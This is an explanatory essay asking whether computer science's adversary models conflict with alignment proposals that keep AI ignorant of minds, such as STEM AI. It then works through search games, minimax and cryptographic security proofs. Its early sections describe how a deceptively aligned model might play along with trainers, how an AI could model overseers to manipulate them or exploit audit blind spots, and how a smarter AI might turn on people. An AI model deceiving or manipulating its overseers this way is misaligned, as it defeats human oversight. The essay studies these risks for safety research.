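# Adversary models in computer science, and what remains without them

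## Why ask whether computer science needs models of opponents?

Computer scientists often judge a design by how it holds up against an opponent. An adversary is anything that a proof or design assumes can choose inputs, messages or actions to make a system fail, and an adversary model states what that opponent can see and do. Cryptographers need such a model to define what makes a cipher secure. Security engineers use one to decide which attacks a network must withstand. Algorithmic game theory deals with poker programs and auctions, where the other participants have their own interests. Researchers in online learning ask how well an algorithm can do when an opponent picks each new piece of data to hurt its performance.

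Several researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, have suggested that an advanced AI would be safer if it knew a lot about the physical and mathematical world and very little about minds. Such an AI might design a drug or prove a theorem, but it would lack the knowledge it needs to deceive anyone. Computer science may not fit this plan as easily as chemistry does, because so much of it concerns opponents.

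### Optimizers and agents

Part of the worry is about what happens inside a trained model. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. Route-planning software is an optimizer because it compares routes and keeps the shortest. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal workings, and an observer cannot settle the question from behaviour alone.

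In machine learning, the training algorithm is an optimizer, since it adjusts the model's parameters until the model scores well on a measure that the programmers chose. The resulting model may be a bundle of rules of thumb, but it may also do its own searching, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer. For example, a network that learns to get through a maze could memorize the turns. If it instead contains a procedure that explores possible paths and picks one that reaches the exit, it is a mesa-optimizer.

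A trained agent's objective may differ from its programmers'. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training happens to be red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training scores would be the same in both cases. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, an agent that seeks red things will navigate competently to the furniture. "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes deceptive alignment as the most worrying failure, in which a model understands what its trainers reward and acts accordingly without sharing their aim.

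Agent modelling means representing another system's goals, beliefs or skill to predict what it will do. A shopkeeper models an agent when she expects a rival to cut prices because the rival wants her customers, but not when she expects rain. One reason to care about agent modelling is that a system needs some knowledge of its trainers to play along with them.

A second reason matters more for computer science. Humans often act as optimizers, so a system that reasons about humans will probably have to reason about optimization, and Hubinger and colleagues suspect that it could reuse the same machinery to do optimization of its own. Predicting a person's decision might even require running something like that person's judgement, including their motives. They offer no experiment to support this hypothesis. The reasoning applies to any optimizer, not only to humans.

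The same paper describes a pull toward mesa-optimization in which no other agent appears at all. Measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates still in play. Training supplies P bits in all. The environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and x is the number of bits of search that the model performs for itself when it meets one of them. Producing a model capable of that search uses up f(x) bits of training. The training algorithm has to spread the remainder over all N situations, so each situation receives

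(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. To put numbers in, suppose that every bit of search by the model costs ten bits of training. With five kinds of situation, one more bit of search takes two bits away from each situation and gives one back, which is a bad bargain. With a hundred kinds, it takes away a tenth of a bit and gives back a whole one. The authors call this a toy model, and the assumption that the situations have nothing in common is a strong one. Still, mathematics is a very varied subject. If the argument is even roughly right, a diet of hard proofs would push a model toward internal search with no human or opponent anywhere in the data.

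### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes one, STEM AI, that leaves people out of the model's training. Developers would train the model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect what a network computes internally, to check that the model is not processing anything outside those subjects. A model with no detailed picture of human behaviour should be much less able to trick the people who run it.

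Hubinger does not think the restricted training set is enough. In the limit of perfect training, the best STEM AIs would probably be malign, because they would have instrumental goals that serve almost any purpose and put them at odds with humans. The sandbox could also fail because a model that reasons only about permitted subjects could still create further models that reason about forbidden ones. That leaves two options for inner alignment, the problem of controlling what the trained model pursues. Developers could try to prevent all mesa-optimization, or they could permit it and ensure that it stays myopic, so that the model picks each output by a fixed standard, such as whether a proof is correct, and gives no weight to the output's later effects.

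Hubinger suggests that either condition should be easier to enforce without human models, because modelling an agent makes a model more prone to become agentic itself. He says this in a parenthesis and gives no evidence. But his claim is about agents, with humans as the example, so anyone who takes it seriously also has to ask whether it applies to the attackers and bidders in a computer science textbook.

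Any attempt to prevent all mesa-optimization faces a difficulty that Hubinger raises about microscope AI, a related proposal in which researchers train a predictor and extract its knowledge without letting it act. The difficulty is that nobody knows whether there is a sensible line between modelling and optimizing. A world model asked for the best action that agent A can take in a given state will quite likely have to run some sort of optimization to find it. Questions about opponents often take this form, such as what an attacker's best move is.

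STEM AI also has a drawback. It could not help align other AI systems, because its safety comes from never thinking about humans, and alignment work consists largely of thinking about them. It could still bring large benefits in areas such as protein folding and nanotechnology, which are Hubinger's examples, but powerful technology might then make advanced AI easier to build without making it easier to control.

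### The case for and against human models

Hubinger cites *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) for the reasons behind this. Its main argument is that audits of an AI's work are less informative when the AI has a model of people. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people check the design before they build it. If the AI knows nothing about people, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design, but if it has a model of what people approve of, the design may look good because it fits that model. The paper compares this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. Leaving out human models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because developers who keep rejecting and debugging flawed systems will also drift toward ones that fool them.

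A programming error can also do more harm in a system that knows what people value than in one that knows only puzzles. In a simple example, a flipped sign makes the AI minimize what it should maximize. Manipulation is a related risk, because a good psychological model lets a system work out which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant regard accurate modelling of humans as very close, in the space of possible designs, to manipulating them. If an AI cares about human values, outsiders can also threaten those values to influence it.

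Their remaining worries depend on the AI simulating something human-like. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. And because humans are agent-like, a system built to predict human preferences is more likely to contain unexpected agents (parts with goals of their own). This last argument is the closest to Hubinger's parenthesis. They think the increase in risk is small, while Hubinger, writing a year later, does not say how large it is.

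Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge difficulties with their own position. It is hard to see how to make good use of an AI that knows nothing about people, or how to specify a complicated task without relying on some understanding of what people mean. Some human abilities may be worth copying for performance alone. Information about people also leaks, since even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer.

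The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a broader exclusion, covering minds of every kind. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that carries out limited tasks and may not model any mind in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The rule applies to its programmers, other AIs, distant civilizations and, to some extent, the AI itself. Such a system could still be extremely good with material objects and technology. The article says, however, that the restriction is very severe and that most other safety problems would remain. The AI would also need a reliable way to notice when a question about something else was turning into a question about a mind. An unsigned comment below the article says that it would be shocking if developers accepted such a large loss of ability, and that an AI that becomes dangerous only when it starts thinking about people probably has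 something deeply wrong with it anyway.

By February 2021 Garrabrant's reasons had shifted towards ease of oversight. In a recorded conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, he said that with twenty years of work, researchers might learn to tell a network that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. He saw no hope of telling a network that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. He therefore drew the line at all modelling of people, which an overseer has some chance of detecting.

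Shah granted that oversight gets harder close to manipulation, though he was more optimistic about it than Garrabrant. He mainly doubted that anyone could train an AI to reason well about science in general without human models. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, shows that an AI can do some superhuman science without them, but Shah thought that learning to reason from humans was much easier than discovering how to reason from scratch. Overall, he put the rival approach, which learns from human feedback, ahead by more than two orders of magnitude. Garrabrant conceded that an AI that gets no guidance on how to reason may end up reasoning in ways nobody can follow.

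Shah also doubted that the approach would scale. An AI somewhat smarter than people may be safe because it does not know enough about them to plot against them. A vastly smarter one with goals may want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It would find people there and could learn about them fast enough to turn on them. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever, and neither of them expected it to work. Garrabrant still wanted people to study it because he was not satisfied with any of the alternatives.

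Some later proposals keep the human data and seek safety by other means. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. It can forecast what an action would change, but training does not reward it for causing that change. According to *AI Safety* (2026), its training data are labeled by source and context so that the system treats human writing as something to observe, not to imitate. Hubinger has since moved in nearly the opposite direction from STEM AI. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues recommend steering predictive models toward predicting humans, because they see the danger in a model that predicts malign AIs.

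### From people to opponents

Hubinger's account of STEM AI and Kumar and Garrabrant's essay are both about humans, and their arguments support a rule against modelling opponents to different degrees. The argument about audits hardly applies, because an AI that knows how an abstract attacker breaks a cipher has learned nothing about what its human reviewers find convincing. The worry about simulated people who suffer does not apply. The argument about mesa-optimization applies fully, since an opponent that searches for the best attack is an optimizer whether or not it is human.

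Manipulation is harder to classify. An audience member suggested to Garrabrant and Shah that an AI that understands agency in general might attack whoever is running it without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant replied that thinking about agents in general is already scary, though less so than thinking about humans. Shah agreed that anyone who builds this kind of barrier should probably put general agency outside it.

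Yudkowsky's proposed ban on modelling minds is mainly aimed at opponents. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* he announced a list of safety principles for a limited AI, which he was writing in 2022 as part of a work of fiction. The list is reproduced in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. One principle is that the AI should never model adversarial minds that are trying to come up with thoughts that will break it, and a ban on modelling any mind is a convenient way to cover that case. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that begins to suspect that hostile aliens built the box it sits in, works out what they would punish, and shapes its work to suit them. The attacker in a cryptographic proof targets a cipher, not the AI studying the cipher, so only the wider ban would cover it.

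Computer science is a less obvious fit for the STEM AI syllabus than its mathematical theorems suggest, because some of its fields involve opponents. Sorting does not, but cryptographers commonly define their subject as communication in the presence of adversaries. The preprint server arXiv also has a category called Computer Science and Game Theory, which includes *Modeling Concurrent Multi-Agent Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026).

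Someone asked Garrabrant how an AI ignorant of people could ever do anything decisive. He imagined a universe whose physics grants unlimited computing power to whoever inverts one particular hash, the output of a function that cryptographers design to be hard to run backwards. The AI there would do computer science until it could invert the hash. On the next question, he worried that perhaps nothing could invert the hash without thinking about agents. The word "adversary" can stand for anything from "every possible input" to a person with a motive, so how seriously to take his worry depends on what the word means in a given piece of computer science and how much of the work can be done without an adversary.

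## What counts as modelling an adversary?

A children's game can illustrate the different kinds of opponent that computer scientists consider. Someone hides an item in one of n boxes, and a searcher opens the boxes one at a time until she finds it, trying to open as few as possible. Mathematicians have studied versions of this game since 1963, and *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) collects the known solutions. The cases below differ mainly in how the item gets into its box.

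### From chance to an adaptive opponent

Suppose chance places the item in one of n boxes, with every box equally likely. Whatever order the searcher uses, she is as likely to find the item on the first look as on any other, so she needs (1 + 2 + … + n)/n = (n + 1)/2 looks on average, or 5.5 for ten boxes. This average is taken over a probability distribution of placements, with no opponent choosing them.

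We now make no assumption about how the item got there, and the searcher always goes from left to right. If the item is in the rightmost box, she needs n looks. Any other fixed order also has a last box, so for every fixed order there is a placement that takes n looks. That placement is the worst-case input, the one on which the algorithm does worst, and nobody need have chosen it. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois define the worst-case complexity of a problem in the same way, as a minimum over algorithms of a maximum over inputs. That maximum is just the largest number in a list, even though an enemy would be interested in it.

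The searcher can protect herself by randomizing. In Lidbetter's method, she arranges the boxes in a circle, picks a starting box at random and continues clockwise. Wherever the item is, its box is equally likely to be the first she opens, the second, or any other up to the last, so she opens (n + 1)/2 boxes on average. The statement now reads "there is a randomized search such that, for every placement, the expected number of boxes opened is (n + 1)/2". The number is the same as in the first case, but the randomness now comes from the searcher, so she needs no assumption about the hider. Computer scientists call this a guarantee against an oblivious adversary, which knows the algorithm but fixes all inputs before seeing the algorithm's random choices.

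An adaptive adversary picks each input after seeing what the algorithm has done so far. In the box game, it can move the item among the unopened boxes, so every box the searcher opens is empty until one remains, and she needs n looks however she randomizes. The quantifiers now alternate. For every first box she opens, the adversary has a reply such that for every second box it has another reply, and so on, until the search has taken n looks.

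*Adversary Arguments*, Jeff Erickson's lecture notes at the University of Illinois, uses almost the same game to prove a lower bound. An algorithm must decide whether an array of n bits contains a 1. The adversary answers 0 whenever the algorithm looks at a bit. If the algorithm stops before looking at every bit and says there is no 1, the adversary puts a 1 in a position it skipped. If the algorithm says there is a 1, the adversary reveals an array of zeros. The algorithm cannot distinguish this adversary from an honest user who filled in the array beforehand.

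Against an algorithm that makes no random choices, such an array always exists, because anyone who knows the algorithm can work out in advance where it will look. The adaptive adversary is then only a convenient way to find a bad input, and it has extra power only against randomized algorithms. *Randomization Helps in Online Graph Exploration* (2026) restates results that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 1990 about online problems, in which the input arrives piece by piece. If the adversary can adapt, and performance is measured as a ratio to the best plan in hindsight, randomized algorithms can guarantee no better ratio than deterministic ones. Whether the adversary can adapt matters in problems such as paging, where a computer decides which data to keep in fast memory.

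### Quantifiers as players

Logicians also treat quantifiers as players in a game. For the sentence "for every number x there is a larger number y", a player called ∀ names x, a player called ∃ replies with y, and ∃ wins if y is larger. ∃ has a winning strategy, which is to add one to x. The sentence is true exactly when ∃ has a winning strategy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* describes how Jaakko Hintikka, who developed many of the games, explained the players' motives. He cast ∃ as "Myself" and ∀ as a hostile Nature that can never be relied on to present the right object. The entry finds this unconvincing, since "the motivation of Nature is irrelevant". The hider's motivation is also irrelevant in all the box games so far, because every theorem would still hold if we replaced the hider with explicit quantifiers.

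### Where goals enter

A hider can favour some boxes without having preferences of its own. Suppose three boxes take one, two and three minutes to search. Lidbetter shows that the hider's best strategy is to choose them with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, in proportion to the search times. The average search then lasts four minutes and ten seconds, whatever order the searcher uses. The bias toward the slow box comes entirely from the time the searcher needs for each box, which she already knows.

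The hider's goals become part of the model when the hider wants something besides a long search. For example, there might be two boxes, one by the hider's chair and one at the far end of the garden. The hider scores one point for each look the searcher needs and two points for avoiding the walk. Choosing the near box gains the two points and loses at most one from a shorter search, so the hider always chooses it. A searcher who knows this scoring finds the item on her first look. One who doesn't can toss a coin to decide where to start, and then needs 1.5 looks on average. The first searcher has treated the hider as a rational agent, a participant that maximizes a utility function. She could not have learned where to look from a statement about every placement, because such a statement also covers the far box.

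People are harder to predict, because knowing their goals isn't enough. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, reanalysed experiments in which students played hide-and-seek with four boxes in a row marked A, B, A, A. The seeker could open only one box. If both players choose at random, as game theory recommends, the seeker wins 25% of the time. Although the rules and prizes were the same for every box, 40% of hiders and 45% of seekers chose the third, the only A that is not at an end. Seekers could therefore expect to win 32% of the time.

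Crawford and Iriberri explain the pattern with a "level-k" model. It starts from an imagined player who is drawn to conspicuous boxes, here the B and the two ends. A level-1 hider avoids those boxes and picks the third, a level-2 seeker anticipates this and looks there, and so on. The explanation is disputed. *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model* (Wolff, 2017) measured in four experiments which options people find conspicuous, and the model could not explain behaviour using any of these measurements. *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames* (Crawford, 2018) answered a different criticism, that the model does not carry over well to other games. A seeker who only wants to win can ignore this dispute if someone has already collected data on how often hiders choose each box.

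A much larger dataset gives an idea of how well players' goals alone predict their choices. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) recorded 93,460 choices by people in 2,416 two-player games. They scored each theory on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network trained on the data gets 100%. The standard prediction from the players' payoffs, that each responds optimally to the other, scored 24%. A behavioural model, which is fitted to data on how people actually choose, scored 82% by allowing for shallow reasoning, mistakes and dislike of risk. All the games had at least one solution in which nobody randomizes, so the figures do not cover hide-and-seek.

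Predicting people also seems to require representing them as thinking about each other. *ElementaryNet* (2025) describes a network built so that it cannot represent strategic reasoning. The network predicted human play poorly in data from 12 experimental studies. When the researchers used it as the starting point for a model of players who reason about one another, the combined model did about as well as GameNet, an earlier network without the restriction.

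### The minimax theorem

The box game with equal search times is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games it usually matters who has to reveal their choice first. If the searcher announces a fixed order for ten boxes, the hider uses the last box and the searcher needs ten looks, but if the hider announces a box, the searcher needs only one.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this advantage disappears when players may randomize. Let A be the table of payoffs to the player who wants a high number. Let x be the probabilities with which that player chooses among a finite set of moves, and y the probabilities that the other player uses. The expected payoff is xᵀAy, and the minimax theorem states that

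max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy.

The common number is the value of the game, which is 5.5 for ten boxes. The hider can guarantee an average of at least 5.5 looks by choosing a box uniformly at random, and the searcher can guarantee an average of at most 5.5 by starting at a random point on the circle. Either player can announce their probabilities without doing worse, provided that the actual draw stays secret.

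Matching pennies is the smallest interesting case. Two players, Even and Odd, each show heads or tails. Even wins a penny from Odd if the coins match, and Odd wins a penny from Even if they differ. If Even shows heads with probability p, Even's expected gain is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 when Odd shows heads and 1 − 2p when Odd shows tails. One of these is negative unless p = 1/2, when both are zero. Odd faces the same calculation, so both should toss a fair coin, and the value of the game is 0. These strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone.

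Even has used only the rules of the game. By the theorem, a minimax strategy secures the value of the game against every opposing strategy. Even is therefore guaranteed to break even against a genius, a broken machine or a small child, and needs no model of the particular opponent.

### When a model of the opponent pays

Flipping a fair coin provides this guarantee, but it also gains nothing from a bad opponent. If Odd shows heads 60% of the time, Even can always show heads and win an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 pennies a round. To do this, Even has to know Odd's habit and trust it to last, because if Odd catches on, Odd can switch to tails and win every round.

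In the box game, a seeker who knows the hiding odds does best to open the likeliest boxes first, if all take equally long. The four-box students hid the item in the four boxes 40%, 36%, 15% and 9% of the time. If they hid the same way from a seeker who could keep looking, she would find the item after 0.40 + 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.09 = 1.93 looks on average, compared with 2.5 for the random start. But a hider who learned her order could make her take four looks by choosing the box she opens last.

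Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested this sort of exploitation on AI models. He used a version of matching pennies with payoffs measured in units of a base prize. Row earns k for matching on Top and Left, 2 for matching on Bottom and Right, and 1 for a mismatch. Column earns 2 for a mismatch and 1 for a match. If Column plays Left with probability c, Row expects ck + (1 − c) from Top and c + 2(1 − c) from Bottom. These are equal when c = 1/k, which is Column's equilibrium strategy. In equilibrium, Row chooses Top half the time whatever k is. Raising k above 2 gives the players partly common interests, because Top and Left then earns the pair more in total than any other outcome. Column can still secure 1.5 on average by flipping a fair coin, but she must know Row's payoffs to find the equilibrium.

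When k was 8 and the models could reason before answering, all six chose Top at least 95% of the time, much as people had in an earlier experiment. In many of the replies Foster read, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities correctly and then chose one move anyway. He also gave the models a random number generator, then used half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's best move and the other half to score that move. Against four of the six models, this opponent earned about 4 to 14% more than it would at equilibrium. No one could have derived this gain from the payoff table, because it came from a record of each model's past choices.

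When players' interests overlap, not knowing how the other will play can hurt both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the first, which is zero-sum, an AI that assumes perfect play expects 3 points but gets 7 because the human blunders. In the second, both players receive the same score. The AI again assumes perfect play and aims for 8 points, but the human fails to do their part and both get 1. Assuming perfect play is safe in the zero-sum game, where the human's mistakes can only help the AI, but not when those mistakes also lower the AI's score.

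Carroll and colleagues had AIs cook soup with a partner in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with a simulated human. Agents trained with a model of human play coordinated better with the simulated human and, to a lesser extent, with real people. But human data may not be essential. The agents in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) trained with a varied set of artificial partners, and people preferred them to agents trained with a model of human play. They still had to learn to work with partners who behave differently from themselves.

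### A three-way test

For any work that mentions an adversary, one can ask what the person or program doing the work needs to know about that adversary.

- **A quantifier:** the work survives if "for every input" or "for every reply to every move" replaces the opponent. The worst-case, oblivious and adaptive box games all pass, as does playing a fair coin in matching pennies.
- **A goal:** the answer depends on what the other side wants. The searcher needs the value of avoiding a walk down the garden, and Column needs the size of Row's prize.
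- **A psychology:** the answer depends on how particular people or machines actually choose, as it does for the seeker who knows about the third box.

Modelling an adversary as an agent starts with its goals, and assumptions about what it can see or do are not enough. If the hider can move the item during a search of n places, the expected number of checks rises from (n + 1)/2 to n, but the proof still doesn't depend on why the hider would move it. Whether agent modelling is needed depends on the task, even within the same game. In matching pennies, a player can guarantee the value of the game with a strategy that works against every opponent. To do better against a careless opponent, the player needs a model of how that opponent chooses.

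### Does a best reply require optimization?

This test arguably misses half of the original worry. Hubinger and colleagues were worried about models that search internally for whatever scores best, and finding a best reply is an optimization problem even when no opponent has a goal. A searcher with ten boxes, for example, wants whichever of the 3,628,800 possible search orders takes the least effort. An AI that practised on such problems might learn this kind of internal search without ever representing another mind.

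Some of these problems, however, need no search. Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky (2017), in *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games*, point out that the searcher can find her best order by dividing each box's probability by its cost and sorting the results, without comparing whole orders. The adversary can be even simpler. In Erickson's proof it answers 0 every time, and in his harder examples it follows a rule a few lines long. Although somebody had to find that rule, a program that follows it is not an optimizer by the definition that Hubinger and colleagues use.

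Solving the whole game takes more work. One of Hellerstein and colleagues' methods computes the searcher's best order against the current hiding odds, raises the odds of boxes that this order reaches late, and repeats. Another uses linear programming, a general technique for optimizing under constraints. Both methods optimize. If two items are hidden, even the best reply is hard to compute, and Hellerstein and colleagues knew of no efficient way to do it. A system that had to find one anyway might well search through the orders.

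The objection shows that removing goals from a problem may leave a need for search, but not that the search involves an agent. The program compares box orders and doesn't use anyone's beliefs. The search also isn't specific to adversaries. As Hellerstein and colleagues note, the searcher's problem is mathematically the same as deciding in which order a machine should process jobs of different length and importance. A rule that banned the box game because it involves optimization would also have to ban factory scheduling.

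## What does a cryptographer assume about the attacker?

Anyone who intercepts an encrypted message can try to read it by trying every possible key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many for any existing computer to try. Most modern cryptography depends on this difference between what is possible in principle and what is feasible to compute. Cryptographers therefore usually assume a computationally bounded adversary, meaning any algorithm that runs within a stated limit, typically a number of steps polynomial in the length of the key. The hider in the box game had no such limit, but this attacker, like most of those hiders, has no goal beyond making the system fail.

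### The indistinguishability game

Suppose a navy sends one encrypted word a day, and the enemy already knows that today's word is either "north" or "south". A cipher that lets the enemy tell which has failed, however well it hides everything else. Goldwasser and Micali built a definition of security on this idea in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984). Cryptographers now usually state it as a game between an attacker and a referee:

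1. The referee picks a key k at random and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker submits messages of its choice, and the referee returns their encryptions under k.
3. The attacker names two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The referee tosses a fair coin to choose one of them and returns its encryption, the challenge.
4. The attacker may submit more messages, including m₀ and m₁ themselves.
5. The attacker guesses which of the two messages the referee encrypted.

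Blind guessing is correct half the time, so the attacker's advantage is its probability of guessing correctly minus 1/2. A scheme is secure against chosen-plaintext attack if every polynomial-time attacker's advantage is negligible, meaning that for every polynomial p, the advantage is below 1/p(n) once the key length n is large enough.

Cryptographers may let the attacker choose which messages are encrypted, and real attackers have managed to do this. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway Island. They had Midway announce by radio, in plain language, that its water plant had broken down, and soon intercepted an encrypted Japanese report that AF was short of water. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes chosen plaintext as the most common assumption in research on ciphers like AES, the Advanced Encryption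 Standard. One line of attacks on a weakened AES assumes that the attacker can obtain 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of its choice. Nobody could collect that many, but researchers can use the figure to measure how far the cipher is from being broken.

A deterministic scheme, which always produces the same ciphertext from a given message and key, loses this game. The attacker asks for the encryption of "north", then names "north" and "south" as its two messages. It guesses "north" if the challenge matches the earlier ciphertext and "south" otherwise. It is right every time, however good the cipher is, so its advantage is 1/2, the largest possible. A secure scheme therefore has to vary its output, usually by using fresh random bits for each message.

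### Proof by reduction

One simple way to do this uses a pseudorandom function. Let F_k be a function that turns n-bit strings into n-bit strings in a way that depends on the key. F is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell F_k, for a random key, from a function picked at random out of all functions on n-bit strings. The algorithm may look up the unknown function's value at any inputs it likes. To encrypt an n-bit message m, the sender picks a random n-bit string r and sends the pair

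(r, F_k(r) XOR m),

where XOR compares two strings and writes 1 wherever they differ. A recipient who has the key computes F_k(r) and applies XOR again to get m back.

The argument that the scheme is secure first replaces F_k with a truly random function f. If the r in the challenge has not come up in any of the attacker's queries, f(r) is a random string unknown to the attacker. The second part of the challenge is then equally likely to be any string, whichever message the referee chose, so the attacker wins exactly half the time. If that r did come up, the attacker can work out f(r) from the earlier reply and read the challenge. With q queries, the chance of a repeat is at most q/2ⁿ. For n = 128 and q = 2⁴⁰, about a trillion queries, this bound is 2⁻⁸⁸, or roughly 3 in 10²⁷.

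The actual scheme uses F_k instead of f. Suppose some attacker A wins noticeably more often against F_k than against f. A cryptographer can then write a program D that tells the two functions apart. D runs A and answers its queries using an unknown function, which is either F_k or f. Whenever A submits a message, D picks a random r, XORs the message with the function's value at r, and returns r with the result. For the challenge, D tosses a coin to choose one of A's two messages and encrypts it the same way. If A guesses correctly which message was chosen, D answers "pseudorandom", and otherwise "random". D's advantage in distinguishing the functions equals the gap between A's two success rates. Since F is pseudorandom, that gap must be some negligible ε, so A's total advantage is at most q/2ⁿ + ε.

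This kind of argument is called a reduction because it reduces the security of the scheme to an assumption about F. D runs A as a black box, passing messages in and reading the guess that comes out. It never examines A's code, so the proof is the same whoever wrote A. In terms of the box games, the attacker is the quantifier "for every polynomial-time algorithm". D follows a rule a few lines long and does no searching.

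The attacker's powers matter a great deal, however. The game has only one challenge, but someone who encrypts 2⁴⁰ secret messages has about a 2⁻⁴⁹ chance of repeating an r, which would reveal the XOR of the two messages that share it. The game also doesn't let the attacker alter a message in transit. Flipping a bit in the second part of the pair flips the same bit of the decrypted message, which could change the amount of a bank transfer. Nor does the proof cover an attacker who measures how long encryption takes. Cryptographers handle such cases by giving the attacker more powers and proving a new theorem, still without asking why the attacker would use those powers.

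### An attacker made of deduction rules

People who analyse protocols, the sequences of messages by which computers identify each other and agree on keys, often assume that only the right key can decrypt a message. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao introduced this approach in 1983. *Formal Verification of Permission Voucher Protocol* (Reaz and Wunder, 2024) lists its three assumptions: nobody can break the encryption, participants can run the protocol any number of times in any role, and the attacker controls the network, so it can intercept, block, replay and forge messages.

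The attacker is then a short list of rules for getting new messages from those it already holds:

- From a pair of messages, it can take out either one.
- From an encrypted message and the key that opens it, it can get the contents.
- From two messages, it can make a pair.
- From a message and a key, it can make the encrypted message.

Halpern and Pucella (2012), in *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, give an algorithm for the attacker's two rules for taking messages apart. It starts with the keys the attacker knows, opens every message they open, adds any keys found inside and repeats until it finds no new ones. It can then check whether the attacker can obtain a given secret. For questions about what another participant holds or knows, it returns only a question mark, as the standard attacker in protocol analysis does not model other agents.

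These rules are enough to find a famous flaw. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets Alice and Bob confirm each other's identity. In simplified form, Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob sends back her number and a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice. Alice then returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob. Each seems to have proved that they can decrypt a message meant for them.

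Gavin Lowe found an attack in 1995. It begins when Alice starts an ordinary run of the protocol with Mallory, a registered participant who happens to be dishonest:

1. Alice sends Mallory her number and name. Mallory opens the message, encrypts the contents for Bob and sends them on.
2. Bob thinks that Alice is contacting him. He replies with both numbers, encrypted for Alice. Mallory cannot open this message, so he forwards it to her.
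3. Alice sees her own number and assumes that the reply comes from Mallory. She sends him Bob's number, encrypted for Mallory.
4. Mallory opens it, encrypts Bob's number for Bob and sends it on.

Bob now believes he is talking to Alice, and Mallory knows both secret numbers. Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to the second message, so Alice, who expects Mallory's name, stops when she finds Bob's.

Mallory only opens, encrypts and forwards messages, so a program can find the attack by trying combinations of the rules, without information about what he hopes to gain. Halpern and Pucella explain that earlier analysts missed the attack because they gave the attacker full control of the network but assumed it was an outsider, not a legitimate participant. To correct this, analysts had to change their assumption about the attacker's position. Deciding which positions real attackers are likely to hold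 is part of threat modelling.

The Dolev–Yao rules can also be too weak. Halpern and Pucella imagine a protocol called Duck-Duck-Goose, in which someone sends the bits of a secret key one after another. Any eavesdropper who knows the protocol will have the key by the end, but the Dolev–Yao attacker has no rule for concluding that the bits make up a key, and it can't guess keys. Halpern and Pucella propose replacing the algorithm that works out what the attacker knows. The new one might check for this pattern or try to factor large numbers, which would add to the attacker's knowledge of the protocol or of mathematics, but not of people.

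### Comparison with a trusted party

Some protocols have to protect participants from one another. Two companies might want to learn which of them made the higher bid without revealing either bid. If both trusted the same accountant, they could tell her their bids and she could announce the winner. Simulation-based security uses this imaginary accountant as the standard. A protocol is secure if, for every efficient attacker in the real protocol, there is an efficient simulator that deals only with the accountant and leads to an outcome that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from the real one. The outcome includes what the honest participants receive. The attacker can then achieve nothing in the real protocol that it couldn't have achieved with the accountant.

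The definition again covers every attacker, although the simulator may depend on the attacker. It does not address whether the companies should want the answer. If two companies compute their average salary bill, each can double the average and subtract its own figure to find the other's. This does not count as a leak in a simulation proof, because the accountant's answer would have revealed it too.

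### Attackers with something to lose

Protecting a joint computation against every possible misbehaviour can take a lot of extra computing. A protocol needs much less if its designers assume that participants will follow it and only study what they receive, but companies that do not trust each other may not accept that assumption. Aumann and Lindell (2007), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, propose an intermediate model, the covert adversary. It is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, perhaps because it has a reputation to protect.

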